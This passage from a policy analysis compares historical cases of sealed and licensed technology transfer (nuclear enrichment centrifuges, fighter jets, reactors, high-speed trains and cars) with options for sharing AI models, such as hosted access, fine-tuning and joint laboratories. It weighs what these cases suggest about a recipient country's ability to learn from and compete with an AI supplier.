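A later agreement, published by the UK government as *Agreement between the Government of the United States of America* (2012), covers other American plants that might use ETC machines. It limits the technology to peaceful use and restricts where the recipient can send it. Those limits apply as long as the equipment stays in the country, even if the agreement ends.

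The agreement also guards against leaks in the other direction, since data from running a plant might teach the Europeans something new. Before any of this data goes to Europe, a US-approved reviewer compares it with a guide to what ETC already knows, and American officials audit a random sample. An AI supplier could similarly learn from its customers by reading their requests and corrections.

These cases are good evidence that a recipient can benefit from a sealed machine, but weak evidence that the seal would stop a determined state. France and the United States already had nuclear weapons, and both had a lot to lose by cheating close allies.

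Sealing enrichment technology also left the United States dependent on foreign technology. World Nuclear News' *US enrichment companies end 2025 on high note* reports that Eunice is the country's only commercial enrichment plant, and that national-security work needs a fully domestic source. The American company Centrus is offering its own centrifuge to meet that need. So even a close ally with a reliable supplier can have good reasons to build its own version.

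### The 2011 rule against replication

In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, then 46 countries that coordinate their nuclear exports, made black-box terms its standard for enrichment plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, circulated the new text as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011). Under these terms, suppliers should avoid transferring design and manufacturing technology "as far as practicable" and provide plants only under conditions that "do not permit or enable replication".

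The rule allows suppliers to share what regulators and operators need for safety, as long as they don't reveal the enabling technology. It applies to enrichment methods proven on a significant scale by the end of 2008. Partners developing a newer method can cooperate more freely until they are about to deploy a prototype. Partners in a joint enrichment company can also share technology with each other, as the owners of ETC do.

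Preventing others from copying an enrichment plant doesn't prevent misuse of the plant itself. Urenco's *USA* lists the capacity of the Eunice plant as 4.3 million units of separative work a year, which would be enough for hundreds of bombs if used for weapons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group therefore wants a binding promise not to enrich above 20%, a design that makes higher enrichment as difficult as possible, and international inspections.

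The guidelines take effect through each country's own laws, and countries can disagree about what "as far as practicable" requires. They also came too late to govern the most interesting sale, Russia's supply of centrifuges to China, which began in the 1990s.

### Russian machines in China

Russia agreed in the early 1990s to build centrifuge plants in China. It supplied finished machines for sites at Hanzhong and Lanzhou but not the technology to make them. Pintat's 2005 report lists China's centrifuge capacity as 1 million units a year, about what the Russian-built plants could produce at the time. Russia later added capacity for another half a million.

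China was meanwhile developing its own centrifuges. In 2013 its state nuclear company announced that Chinese-made machines were working on an industrial scale at Lanzhou, about 15 years after the first Russian plant opened. Chinese machines now provide most of the country's enrichment capacity.

How much China's own centrifuges draw on Russian technology is disputed. Chinese accounts emphasise domestic research that began in the late 1950s, long before the Russian machines arrived. Some foreign specialists suspect that Chinese engineers studied or copied the imports. Both could be partly true. A detailed comparison of the designs would help settle the question, but neither country has published one. Even if Chinese engineers never opened a Russian centrifuge, they would have learned how a good plant performs by operating thousands of them.

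Of these cases, this one comes closest to a capable state holding a rival's sealed equipment for years. China already had nuclear weapons, so Russia's losses were mainly commercial. Russia lost much of a large market and gained a potential competitor. The same happened more openly with the Su-27 fighter, which Russia licensed China to build.

### Selling fuel without the plant

Russia founded the International Uranium Enrichment Centre in 2007 at Angarsk in Siberia. Other countries can buy shares in the centre, which assure them enrichment services but give them no access to the technology, and the enrichment machines stay in Russia. Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Armenia joined. Russia also keeps a reserve of reactor fuel material there for countries whose supply is disrupted for political reasons.

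Angarsk is the enrichment equivalent of API access, and no technology is publicly known to have leaked to its shareholders. But none of them seemed likely to build a centrifuge programme of its own. A share also guarantees little, as Ukraine found when Russia, where the enrichment business it partly owned was located, later invaded it.

In the 1970s, Iran bought an indirect stake of about 10% in Eurodif, the company that ran France's old enrichment plant, and lent money for the plant's construction. After the 1979 revolution, Iran never received enriched uranium from the plant. When Russia offered in 2005 to enrich uranium for Iran on Russian soil, Iran insisted on keeping enrichment at home. It had other motives, including keeping open the option of building a weapon, but its experience with Eurodif gave it a strong argument against relying on foreign plants.

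### Could a determined state manage without the design?

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) challenges the idea that controlling technology can still stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Kemp argues that nearly every state can now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or export-controlled materials.

Kemp studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary engineering caught up. More than a dozen countries developed centrifuges independently, but many, including Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. He thinks security threats and the desire for status matter more than access to machines.

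The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation Risk* describes how a contractor for the US Atomic Energy Commission warned early on that even a relatively undeveloped country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant. The contractor thought such a country would need help from more experienced ones to do it quickly, and Pakistan got that help from stolen designs.

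Secrecy can therefore still delay a capable state, even if Kemp is right that it can't stop one, and it can stop a badly organised state. Libya bought designs and components through Khan's network but never got a working enrichment plant, which Kemp attributes to the country's weak institutions. A state with few AI researchers might similarly struggle to use leaked training methods, though it would have much less trouble running leaked weights.

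### Weaker versions and anti-tamper design

Arms exporters must assume that an enemy will eventually capture some of what they sell, so they sometimes export weaker versions. The Soviet Union sold T-72 tanks with poorer armour than its own army used, and the United States exports Abrams tanks without its own depleted-uranium armour. A captured tank then reveals less, but the customer gets less protection, much as a customer gets less from an older AI model.

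Anti-tamper design is meant to stop someone who has the equipment from learning how it works. Engineers can encrypt the software, coat chips so that removing the coating destroys the circuits, or make the memory erase itself when someone opens the case. The US Defense Department describes the aim as preventing or delaying exploitation, which implies that a capable opponent may eventually succeed. Governments keep the methods and any failures secret, so outsiders can't calculate how often these protections work.

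The Sidewinder, an American heat-seeking missile, had no comparable protection in 1958. On 24 September that year, Taiwanese pilots fired Sidewinders at Chinese fighters, the missile's first use in combat. At least one failed to explode, and China recovered it. In the usual account, it stuck in a Chinese fighter that flew home.

China eventually gave a Sidewinder missile to the Soviet Union, whose engineers copied it as the K-13. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later complained that the Chinese had taken months to hand it over and had withheld a small part of its sensor. The copy still entered service within about two years. One Soviet engineer compared the Sidewinder to a university course in missile design, because it taught his colleagues methods they could use in later weapons.

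The United States had given the missile to a trusted ally, which used it as intended. A supplier that arms a recipient at war can lose its technology without anyone breaking an agreement.

### The F-35's source code

Eight countries joined the United States in paying to develop the F-35 fighter, which depends heavily on software. But in 2009 a Pentagon official said that none of them would receive the source code, the human-readable instructions engineers use to build the software. In 2006 Britain had threatened to leave the project unless it could operate and upgrade its aircraft independently, but it settled for assurances.

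Partners can still adapt the aircraft in limited ways. They work in laboratories in the United States to help prepare its mission data, the files that describe enemy radars and missiles. Israel, a customer rather than a development partner, negotiated the right to add some of its own electronic equipment. This resembles hosted fine-tuning, since a customer can adapt the product without receiving its code.

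No leak of the F-35's full source code is publicly known. But withholding the code from allied air forces did not protect suppliers' computers, and other information about the aircraft has leaked from them. The press reported in 2009 that hackers had copied several terabytes of design data from contractors' computers. In 2017 the Australian government disclosed that a hacker had taken restricted data on the F-35 and other weapons from a subcontractor with about 50 employees.

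The United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 after Turkey bought Russia's S-400 air-defence system. American officials feared that the system's radars would collect data on the F-35 in flight and help Russia learn to detect it. This is the closest parallel to distillation in arms exports, because an observer could learn something valuable without opening the aircraft.

### Sealed reactors for Australia

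Under AUKUS, a security partnership announced in 2021, Australia plans to buy at least three American nuclear-powered submarines from the early 2030s. It will later build others to a joint design with Britain. The reactors will arrive as complete, welded units with enough fuel for each submarine's whole life. Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel for the programme.

The fuel will contain weapons-grade uranium. The three governments say that Australia couldn't use it in a bomb without chemically processing it in facilities that the country doesn't have and won't seek. The safeguards therefore depend on both the welded unit, which restricts access to the fuel, and Australia's promise not to seek the facilities needed to process it.

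But Australian sailors have to learn how to run the sealed reactor and respond to accidents, so training will transfer some American and British reactor knowledge. The fuel is also hard to check because inspectors can't open a reactor on patrol, so Australia has been negotiating with the IAEA over how to account for the uranium without revealing the submarine's secrets.

No reactor has been delivered, so the seal hasn't been tested in this case. But the case shows that black-box sharing can require a lot of trust, even when the unit is sealed and the recipient has renounced the equipment needed to misuse it.

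### South Korea's radar

South Korea agreed in 2014 to buy 40 F-35s and hoped to receive technology for its own fighter in return. In April 2015 the United States refused to transfer four of the technologies South Korea wanted: an advanced radar, an infrared search system, a targeting device and a radio jammer.

The South Korean government decided to develop them at home. In 2016 it chose the company now called Hanwha Systems to build the radar, and it unveiled a prototype in August 2020, about five years after the refusal. The fighter, now called the KF-21, first flew in July 2022. South Korea has since begun producing it and offering it for export.

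The refusal was only one reason for this success. South Korea could replace the refused technologies because it already had skilled engineers, money and another country willing to help. Its researchers had worked on similar radars since the 2000s, and an Israeli company helped test the new one. Even so, the KF-21 still uses an American-designed engine.

The refusal gained Washington some time but lost it influence. If it had provided a sealed radar, it could have restricted exports and controlled upgrades. South Korea might have developed its own anyway, but it would have had less reason to hurry. An AI supplier faces the same choice with a country that already has good researchers and chips.

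### Where AI is different

After Khan returned to Pakistan, his colleagues still had to buy materials, make thousands of machines and learn to run them. They didn't produce weapons-grade uranium until the 1980s, so other governments had years to notice the purchases and interfere. By contrast, someone who stole an AI model's weights could start using them within hours if they had the chips, and could copy them for allies at almost no cost.

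Inspectors can also account for centrifuges more easily than model weights, because a missing centrifuge changes the count, while a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place. Even if the weights were encrypted, whoever held the copy could study the encryption, as someone who captures a missile can study how it was sealed.

The most important difference between uranium enrichment and AI is how much customers can learn from the product. Reactor fuel enriched in New Mexico is almost the same as fuel enriched in Siberia, and a customer could study it for years without learning how to build either plant's centrifuges. But an AI model's answers can be used to train another model, even if the original model stays sealed.

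The failures through people and suppliers apply much better to AI. An AI developer's staff know its methods, and its contractors may hold valuable data, as FDO did for Urenco. A careless contractor at home could still expose a model that was sealed before being sent abroad.

An AI service would be most like enriched uranium if it sold only simple results, such as a yes or no on each benefit claim. A customer would learn very little from those results beyond that one task. But a supplier that sold nothing else would not be offering the conversation, explanations and code that many customers want from AI.

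## When has licensed technology turned the buyer into a competitor?

Licensing has turned buyers into competitors when they already had skilled engineers, a home market big enough to practise on and a strong reason to stop depending on the supplier. After four years, Chinese train-makers dropped one of the suppliers that had taught them, while some other buyers got decades of foreign help and never caught up. Unlike sellers of sealed centrifuges, who tried to teach their customers nothing, these licensors agreed to teach part of what they knew, so the outcome depended on how much the buyer could learn.

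### Why some buyers learn more than others

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define the term as a company's ability to recognise the value of outside information, absorb it and put it to commercial use. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the company already knows about the subject. They cite an experiment in which students learned the programming language LISP much more effectively if they already knew another language, Pascal.

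Companies build absorptive capacity by doing their own research, by manufacturing, or by sending staff for advanced training. Brief exposure to a subject isn't enough. A single expert isn't enough either, because colleagues need some background to understand what the expert tells them. Cohen and Levinthal also warn that a company that doesn't invest in a field early may be unable to develop this capacity later.

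### China's high-speed trains

China was developing its own fast trains before it bought foreign ones. In 2003 engineers were testing the China Star, which had a top speed of 270 km/h, according to an article by the Chinese magazine Caixin on ChinaFile. Experts at an industry forum that year found it significantly less advanced and less reliable than foreign trains. A new railways minister then abandoned the China Star and offered foreign companies access to the Chinese market in return for their technology.

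According to Barrett's *Chinese High Speed Rail Leapfrog Development* (2014), foreign bidders in the first round, in June 2004, had to sign technology transfer agreements with Chinese manufacturers, put a Chinese brand on the trains and hand over later improvements. Hitachi and Nippon Sharyo refused to sell their technology, but Kawasaki, Alstom and Bombardier accepted. Siemens demanded €390 million for its technology and lost the first round. It returned in 2005 on worse terms, and Caixin reports that it eventually cut its fee to €80 million.

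Kawasaki (2004) announced an order for 60 trains. It would finish the first three in Japan and send six as kits. Its partner in Qingdao, Sifang, would build the other 51 with technology Kawasaki transferred.

*International Technology Transfer and Domestic Innovation* (Lin, Qin and Xie, 2016) describes a typical contract as having four parts: joint adaptation of a foreign design to Chinese conditions, access to blueprints, manufacturing instructions, and training for engineers. The suppliers kept the design principles and the data behind them. Chinese engineers learned "the how but not the why", so they had to work out the reasons themselves if they wanted to develop a new version.

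CSR, the state company that owned Sifang, ended the partnership with Kawasaki in 2008 and began building new versions of the train alone.

#### Who owned the result?

Kawasaki says its licence allowed China to use the technology only at home. *Did China steal Japan's high-speed train?* (Fitzpatrick, 2013) quotes Harada Takuma, who worked on the project for Kawasaki: "We had a legal agreement; we felt safe." China's Railways Ministry replied that Chinese engineers had improved the technology so much that the trains were now distinctively Chinese. Kawasaki planned to sue for patent infringement but backed down, so no court settled the matter.

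The other suppliers disagreed about how much they had given away. Barrett quotes an Alstom director's estimate that about 90% of China's high-speed technology came from foreign partners or equipment. Alstom's chief executive blamed Siemens for letting know-how leak, and said companies could work in China without handing over key technology. Bombardier's president in China was proud of transferring whatever the Chinese market needed.

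Some Chinese experts also doubted that the country had learned enough. Liu Youmei, the China Star's chief engineer, told Caixin that "we don't understand the core technology". He may have been biased, because he had lost his own project to the foreign trains, but the supply of brakes supports his point. The German company Knorr-Bremse built its own factory in Suzhou without transferring its technology, and by about 2012 it had supplied 80% of the brake components on Chinese fast trains. Ma (2010), at a Chinese government research centre, wrote that increasing production capacity was still far from catching up technologically.

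China became independent of its foreign suppliers in stages. It could do without Kawasaki four years after the original contracts of 2004, and in 2017 it put the Fuxing, a train built to Chinese standards, into service. The first complete Chinese high-speed railway abroad opened in Indonesia in 2023, 19 years after the contracts. Yicai Global's *China's High-Speed Rail* cites an estimate that 90% of the supply chain is now made in China, though that could include parts from foreign-owned factories like Knorr-Bremse's.

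#### How China worked out the rest

Government money and university research helped Chinese engineers work out what the suppliers had withheld. Barrett reports that the science ministry put nearly 10 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) into a programme with 25 universities, 11 research institutes and 51 laboratories and engineering centres. Siemens trained 1,000 engineers from CNR, the other big state train-maker, according to China Briefing's *On the Fast-Track*. The engineers also had plenty of practice. The World Bank (2019) counted over 25,000 kilometres of high-speed line opened since 2008, far more than in the rest of the world combined.

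Lin and colleagues measured the effect of the technology transfers on patents. They compared cities with and without CSR or CNR factories, rail-related technologies with others, and the years before and after 2004. Patent applications rose by 42% in the cities and technologies that received the transfers. The increase was still 20% after they excluded CSR, CNR and their certified rail suppliers, so other companies benefited too. The increase was larger in cities whose universities were already strong in related research, as absorptive capacity would predict. But patents are a rough measure of skill, and most of the growth among the direct recipients was in the type of patent China grants for smaller improvements.

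The licences probably saved China several years. A ministry spokesman said that China might have needed more than a decade to catch up on its own, though he was defending his ministry's policy.

### Fighters and reactors

In the mid-1990s Russia licensed China to build 200 Su-27 fighters from kits. China stopped after about 100 and produced its own version, the J-11B, with Chinese radar and electronics. It entered service around 2007. Russian officials called it an illegal copy. China's state aircraft company replied that aircraft can look alike without being copies.

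China took much longer to replace the engines, because Russia had supplied them complete. China's own engine was unreliable at first, so although Russia lost half of its aircraft order, it kept selling China fighter engines well into the 2010s.

South Korea's reactor programme involved much closer cooperation. In 1987 the American company Combustion Engineering agreed to help design two reactors and transfer the technology. South Korea had already operated reactors for almost a decade, and its engineers worked on the design alongside Combustion Engineering's staff in Connecticut, so they could ask why the Americans had made each choice. South Korea later built 12 reactors of a standard domestic design, the OPR-1000, and then developed the larger APR1400. In 2009 it beat Western competitors to a contract for four APR1400s in the United Arab Emirates.

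World Nuclear News' *US court dismisses Westinghouse case against Korea* traces South Korea's APR1400 reactor to a Combustion Engineering design, the System 80+. Westinghouse, which had bought Combustion Engineering's designs in 2000, sued in October 2022 to stop further exports without its permission. Westinghouse wanted royalties, while the South Korean exporter KHNP said its licence let it export freely without paying any, according to KED Global. A US court dismissed the suit in 2023 because only the US attorney general can enforce the law Westinghouse sued under, so the court did not decide who owned the technology.

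The companies settled in January 2025. Steptoe (2025), a law firm that represented the South Korean side, says the dispute concerned a 1997 licence and that the settlement terms are confidential. South Korean newspapers later reported that KHNP and its parent had promised Westinghouse large payments and supply contracts for every reactor they export. If so, Westinghouse, the original supplier, will profit from its competitor's exports decades after sharing its technology.

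China negotiated better terms for Westinghouse's AP1000. Under agreements signed in 2007, Westinghouse supplied four reactors and transferred design documents, and China would own the rights to new versions that were large enough. Construction of a larger Chinese version, the CAP1400, began in 2019. Theft may also have helped, since US prosecutors accused Chinese military hackers of stealing AP1000 pipe designs during the partnership. China's main export reactor, the Hualong One, comes from a different line with French origins, so the Westinghouse licence wasn't China's only source of expertise.

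### Why Chinese carmakers took so long

Chinese carmakers had foreign partners for over 20 years before most of them sold many cars of their own. The first joint venture dates from 1983, and Volkswagen formed one with the company now called SAIC in 1984. The early ventures mostly assembled imported kits, which taught the Chinese carmakers little. In 1994 the government banned such kits, required research centres and local parts, and capped foreign ownership at 50%.

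SAIC launched its own Roewe brand only in 2006, and based the brand's first model on a British design bought from MG Rover. One reason for the delay was that the state-owned partners could earn good profits from Volkswagens and Buicks without designing anything. A former Chinese industry minister compared the joint ventures to opium. ByteDance's founder reportedly had a similar worry, that copying Claude would leave his company permanently behind.

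*Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2024) studies how much the Chinese partners learned. It uses surveys of car owners from 2001 to 2014, which record defects and satisfaction for separate features such as engines, seats and fuel economy.

| Defects per 100 cars | 2001–2003 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint ventures | 276 | 95 |
| Chinese carmakers with a foreign partner | 485 | 123 |
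| Chinese carmakers without one | 348 | 133 |

The carmakers with foreign partners improved most, but other differences between the companies could explain this. For example, all of them were state-owned, whereas some of the others were private. Bai and colleagues therefore looked at whether each company picked up its own partner's strengths. BMW's joint venture with the Chinese company Brilliance makes cars with good engines, so if Brilliance learned from BMW, its own cars should also have unusually good engines.

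Chinese carmakers did slightly better on the features where their joint ventures' cars did well. When a joint venture's car scored one standard deviation higher on some feature, its Chinese partner's cars in the same class scored 0.098 standard deviations higher on it than other Chinese companies' cars did. (A standard deviation measures the typical spread of scores.) The link was stronger where more workers had moved between the companies and where the companies shared more parts suppliers. Patent transfers explained very little of the link.

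In the published version, Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2025) estimate that these ownership ties account for 8.3% of the quality improvement in the partners' own cars. This shows that owning half of a joint venture gave a company only a small advantage over its Chinese rivals. Foreign investment may still have mattered a lot, because the estimate leaves out anything foreign companies taught the whole Chinese industry, for instance by training local suppliers.

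The strongest Chinese competitor, BYD, came from outside these partnerships. It started as a battery maker and used what it knew about batteries to build electric cars. In 2023 Volkswagen bought a stake in another independent Chinese carmaker, Xpeng, to gain access to its technology.

### The price of entering the Chinese market

Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott (2015), in *Quid Pro Quo*, built an economic model of China's policy of trading market access for technology. They found large gains for China and losses for the countries that invested there. Prescott (2015), in *The Costs of Quid Pro Quo*, compared the policy to a tax that foreign companies pay in technology instead of money.

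They inferred the size of this tax from investment data, by calculating how much technology foreign companies must have handed over for the model to match actual investment. By this estimate, more than half of the technology that Chinese companies owned in 2010 came from foreign firms. The policy also made new research less profitable for foreign companies and left advanced countries with about 5% less technical knowledge than they would otherwise have had. These are model results rather than measurements, because the contracts are secret.

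Companies agreed to share technology partly because the rights they shared usually applied only in China. When a Chinese and a foreign company jointly owned a Chinese patent, the Chinese company was almost never named on the equivalent patent abroad. Prescott still expected some leakage, and the Kawasaki dispute shows how it can happen. A patent covers a particular invention, but engineers can use what they have learned to design something different enough to sell abroad without infringing it.

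Much of China's bargaining power came from the size of its market. A company that refused China's terms gave up a huge number of sales, far more than it would have lost by refusing a small country's terms.

### Buyers that never caught up

Malaysia founded the carmaker Proton in 1983 with Mitsubishi as its partner, and Proton based its first car on a Mitsubishi design. The government protected Proton with high tariffs, and at its peak the company sold more than half the cars in the country. Proton later bought the British company Lotus and learned enough to develop its own engine, but it never became a serious competitor abroad. In 2017 the Chinese company Geely bought 49.9% of Proton, which then began selling a Geely model under the Proton name.

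Proton had little experience designing cars and a small home market. Malaysians bought fewer than 600,000 vehicles in 2017, while the Chinese bought 24.7 million passenger cars. Designing a new car costs much the same whether a company sells 50,000 or a million, so Proton had to recover that cost from far fewer buyers.

India licensed a fighter from the same Russian family as China did, but it hasn't produced an independent version. It agreed in 2000 to build 140 Su-30s and has made most of their parts locally. It has also developed a different fighter, the Tejas, which uses an American engine. India had skilled engineers, state funding and a large air force, but it had less reason than China to break away from its supplier because it had friendly relations with Russia and could buy weapons from the West, while China was under Western arms embargoes.

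### Comparing the cases

| Case | Skill beforehand | Access to design reasons | Contact between staff | Home market | State support | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese trains | High | Little | Extensive training | Very large | Very large | Did without Kawasaki after 4 years; own standard design after 13 |
| Chinese fighters | High, except engines | Little | Help with assembly | Large | Large | Own version after about 10 years; engines took longer |
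| South Korean reactors | Moderate | Good | Joint design team | Medium | Large | Major export after 22 years |
| Chinese AP1000s | High | Fairly good | Extensive training | Very large | Large | Began building its own version after 12 years |
| Chinese car partners | Low | Little | Workers changed employers | Very large | Large | Over 20 years to launch most of their own brands |
| Malaysia's Proton | Low | Little | Training by Mitsubishi | Small | Large | Never a serious competitor abroad |

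A buyer's prior skill best predicts how quickly it learned. State funding is a poor predictor because every government in these cases spent heavily. A large market helped China's train-makers much more than its state-owned carmakers, which could sell their partners' cars instead of their own. Knowing why the seller designed the technology as it did seems valuable, but Chinese train engineers managed without much of that knowledge.

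Six well-known cases are too few to separate the effects of five factors, especially since reactors take much longer to build than trains. The comparison also leaves out motive, which best explains why China broke with its fighter supplier and India didn't.

### What these cases predict for AI

A recipient learns even less from hosted access than from these licences, because its engineers never see how the supplier trained the model. Even if they copied the model's answers, they wouldn't learn why the supplier's methods work.

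Hosted fine-tuning resembles assembling trains from kits. Engineers practise preparing examples and measuring results, while the supplier keeps the original training methods secret. The experience is useful for a beginner, but an established laboratory would gain little because it can already get more practice on open-weight models.

A joint AI laboratory would be much riskier, because visiting researchers would work with the supplier's staff every day and learn the reasons behind its designs. They would hear which experiments had failed and why the supplier had chosen one training method over another, which they couldn't learn from a finished model. They might also learn faster than South Korea's reactor engineers did, because an AI laboratory can train a small test model in days. The supplier could limit the joint laboratory to applications, safety tests and older models, and keep it separate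 from the teams that train its frontier models. But staff would still talk to each other, and the supplier couldn't take back what visitors learned.

Contract terms would give the supplier limited protection. A recipient could promise to keep what its engineers learned out of any frontier programme, much as Kawasaki's partner reportedly promised not to export. But once those engineers had combined the supplier's methods with their own, an inspector would struggle to tell the two apart. The supplier would have more leverage if the recipient still needed something it couldn't make, as China needed Russian engines. In AI, that would probably be advanced chips.

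China already has the skill, market and state funding to make good use of a joint laboratory, so even one with a narrow scope could shorten its lag in AI capability. A country with few AI researchers is more like Malaysia in 1983. Its engineers could learn a great deal from a joint laboratory and still lack the chips, money and experienced colleagues to build a frontier model. A supplier can therefore share much more with such a country, at least for some years.

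That country should still be wary of accepting only hosted access. If Cohen and Levinthal are right that neglecting a field early can prevent entry later, ten years without training models could leave the country unable to build its own even after the agreement ended. Several small countries could reduce this risk by pooling their researchers, money and markets. The supplier would then have to judge them by their combined skill, which might be enough to make them a competitor.
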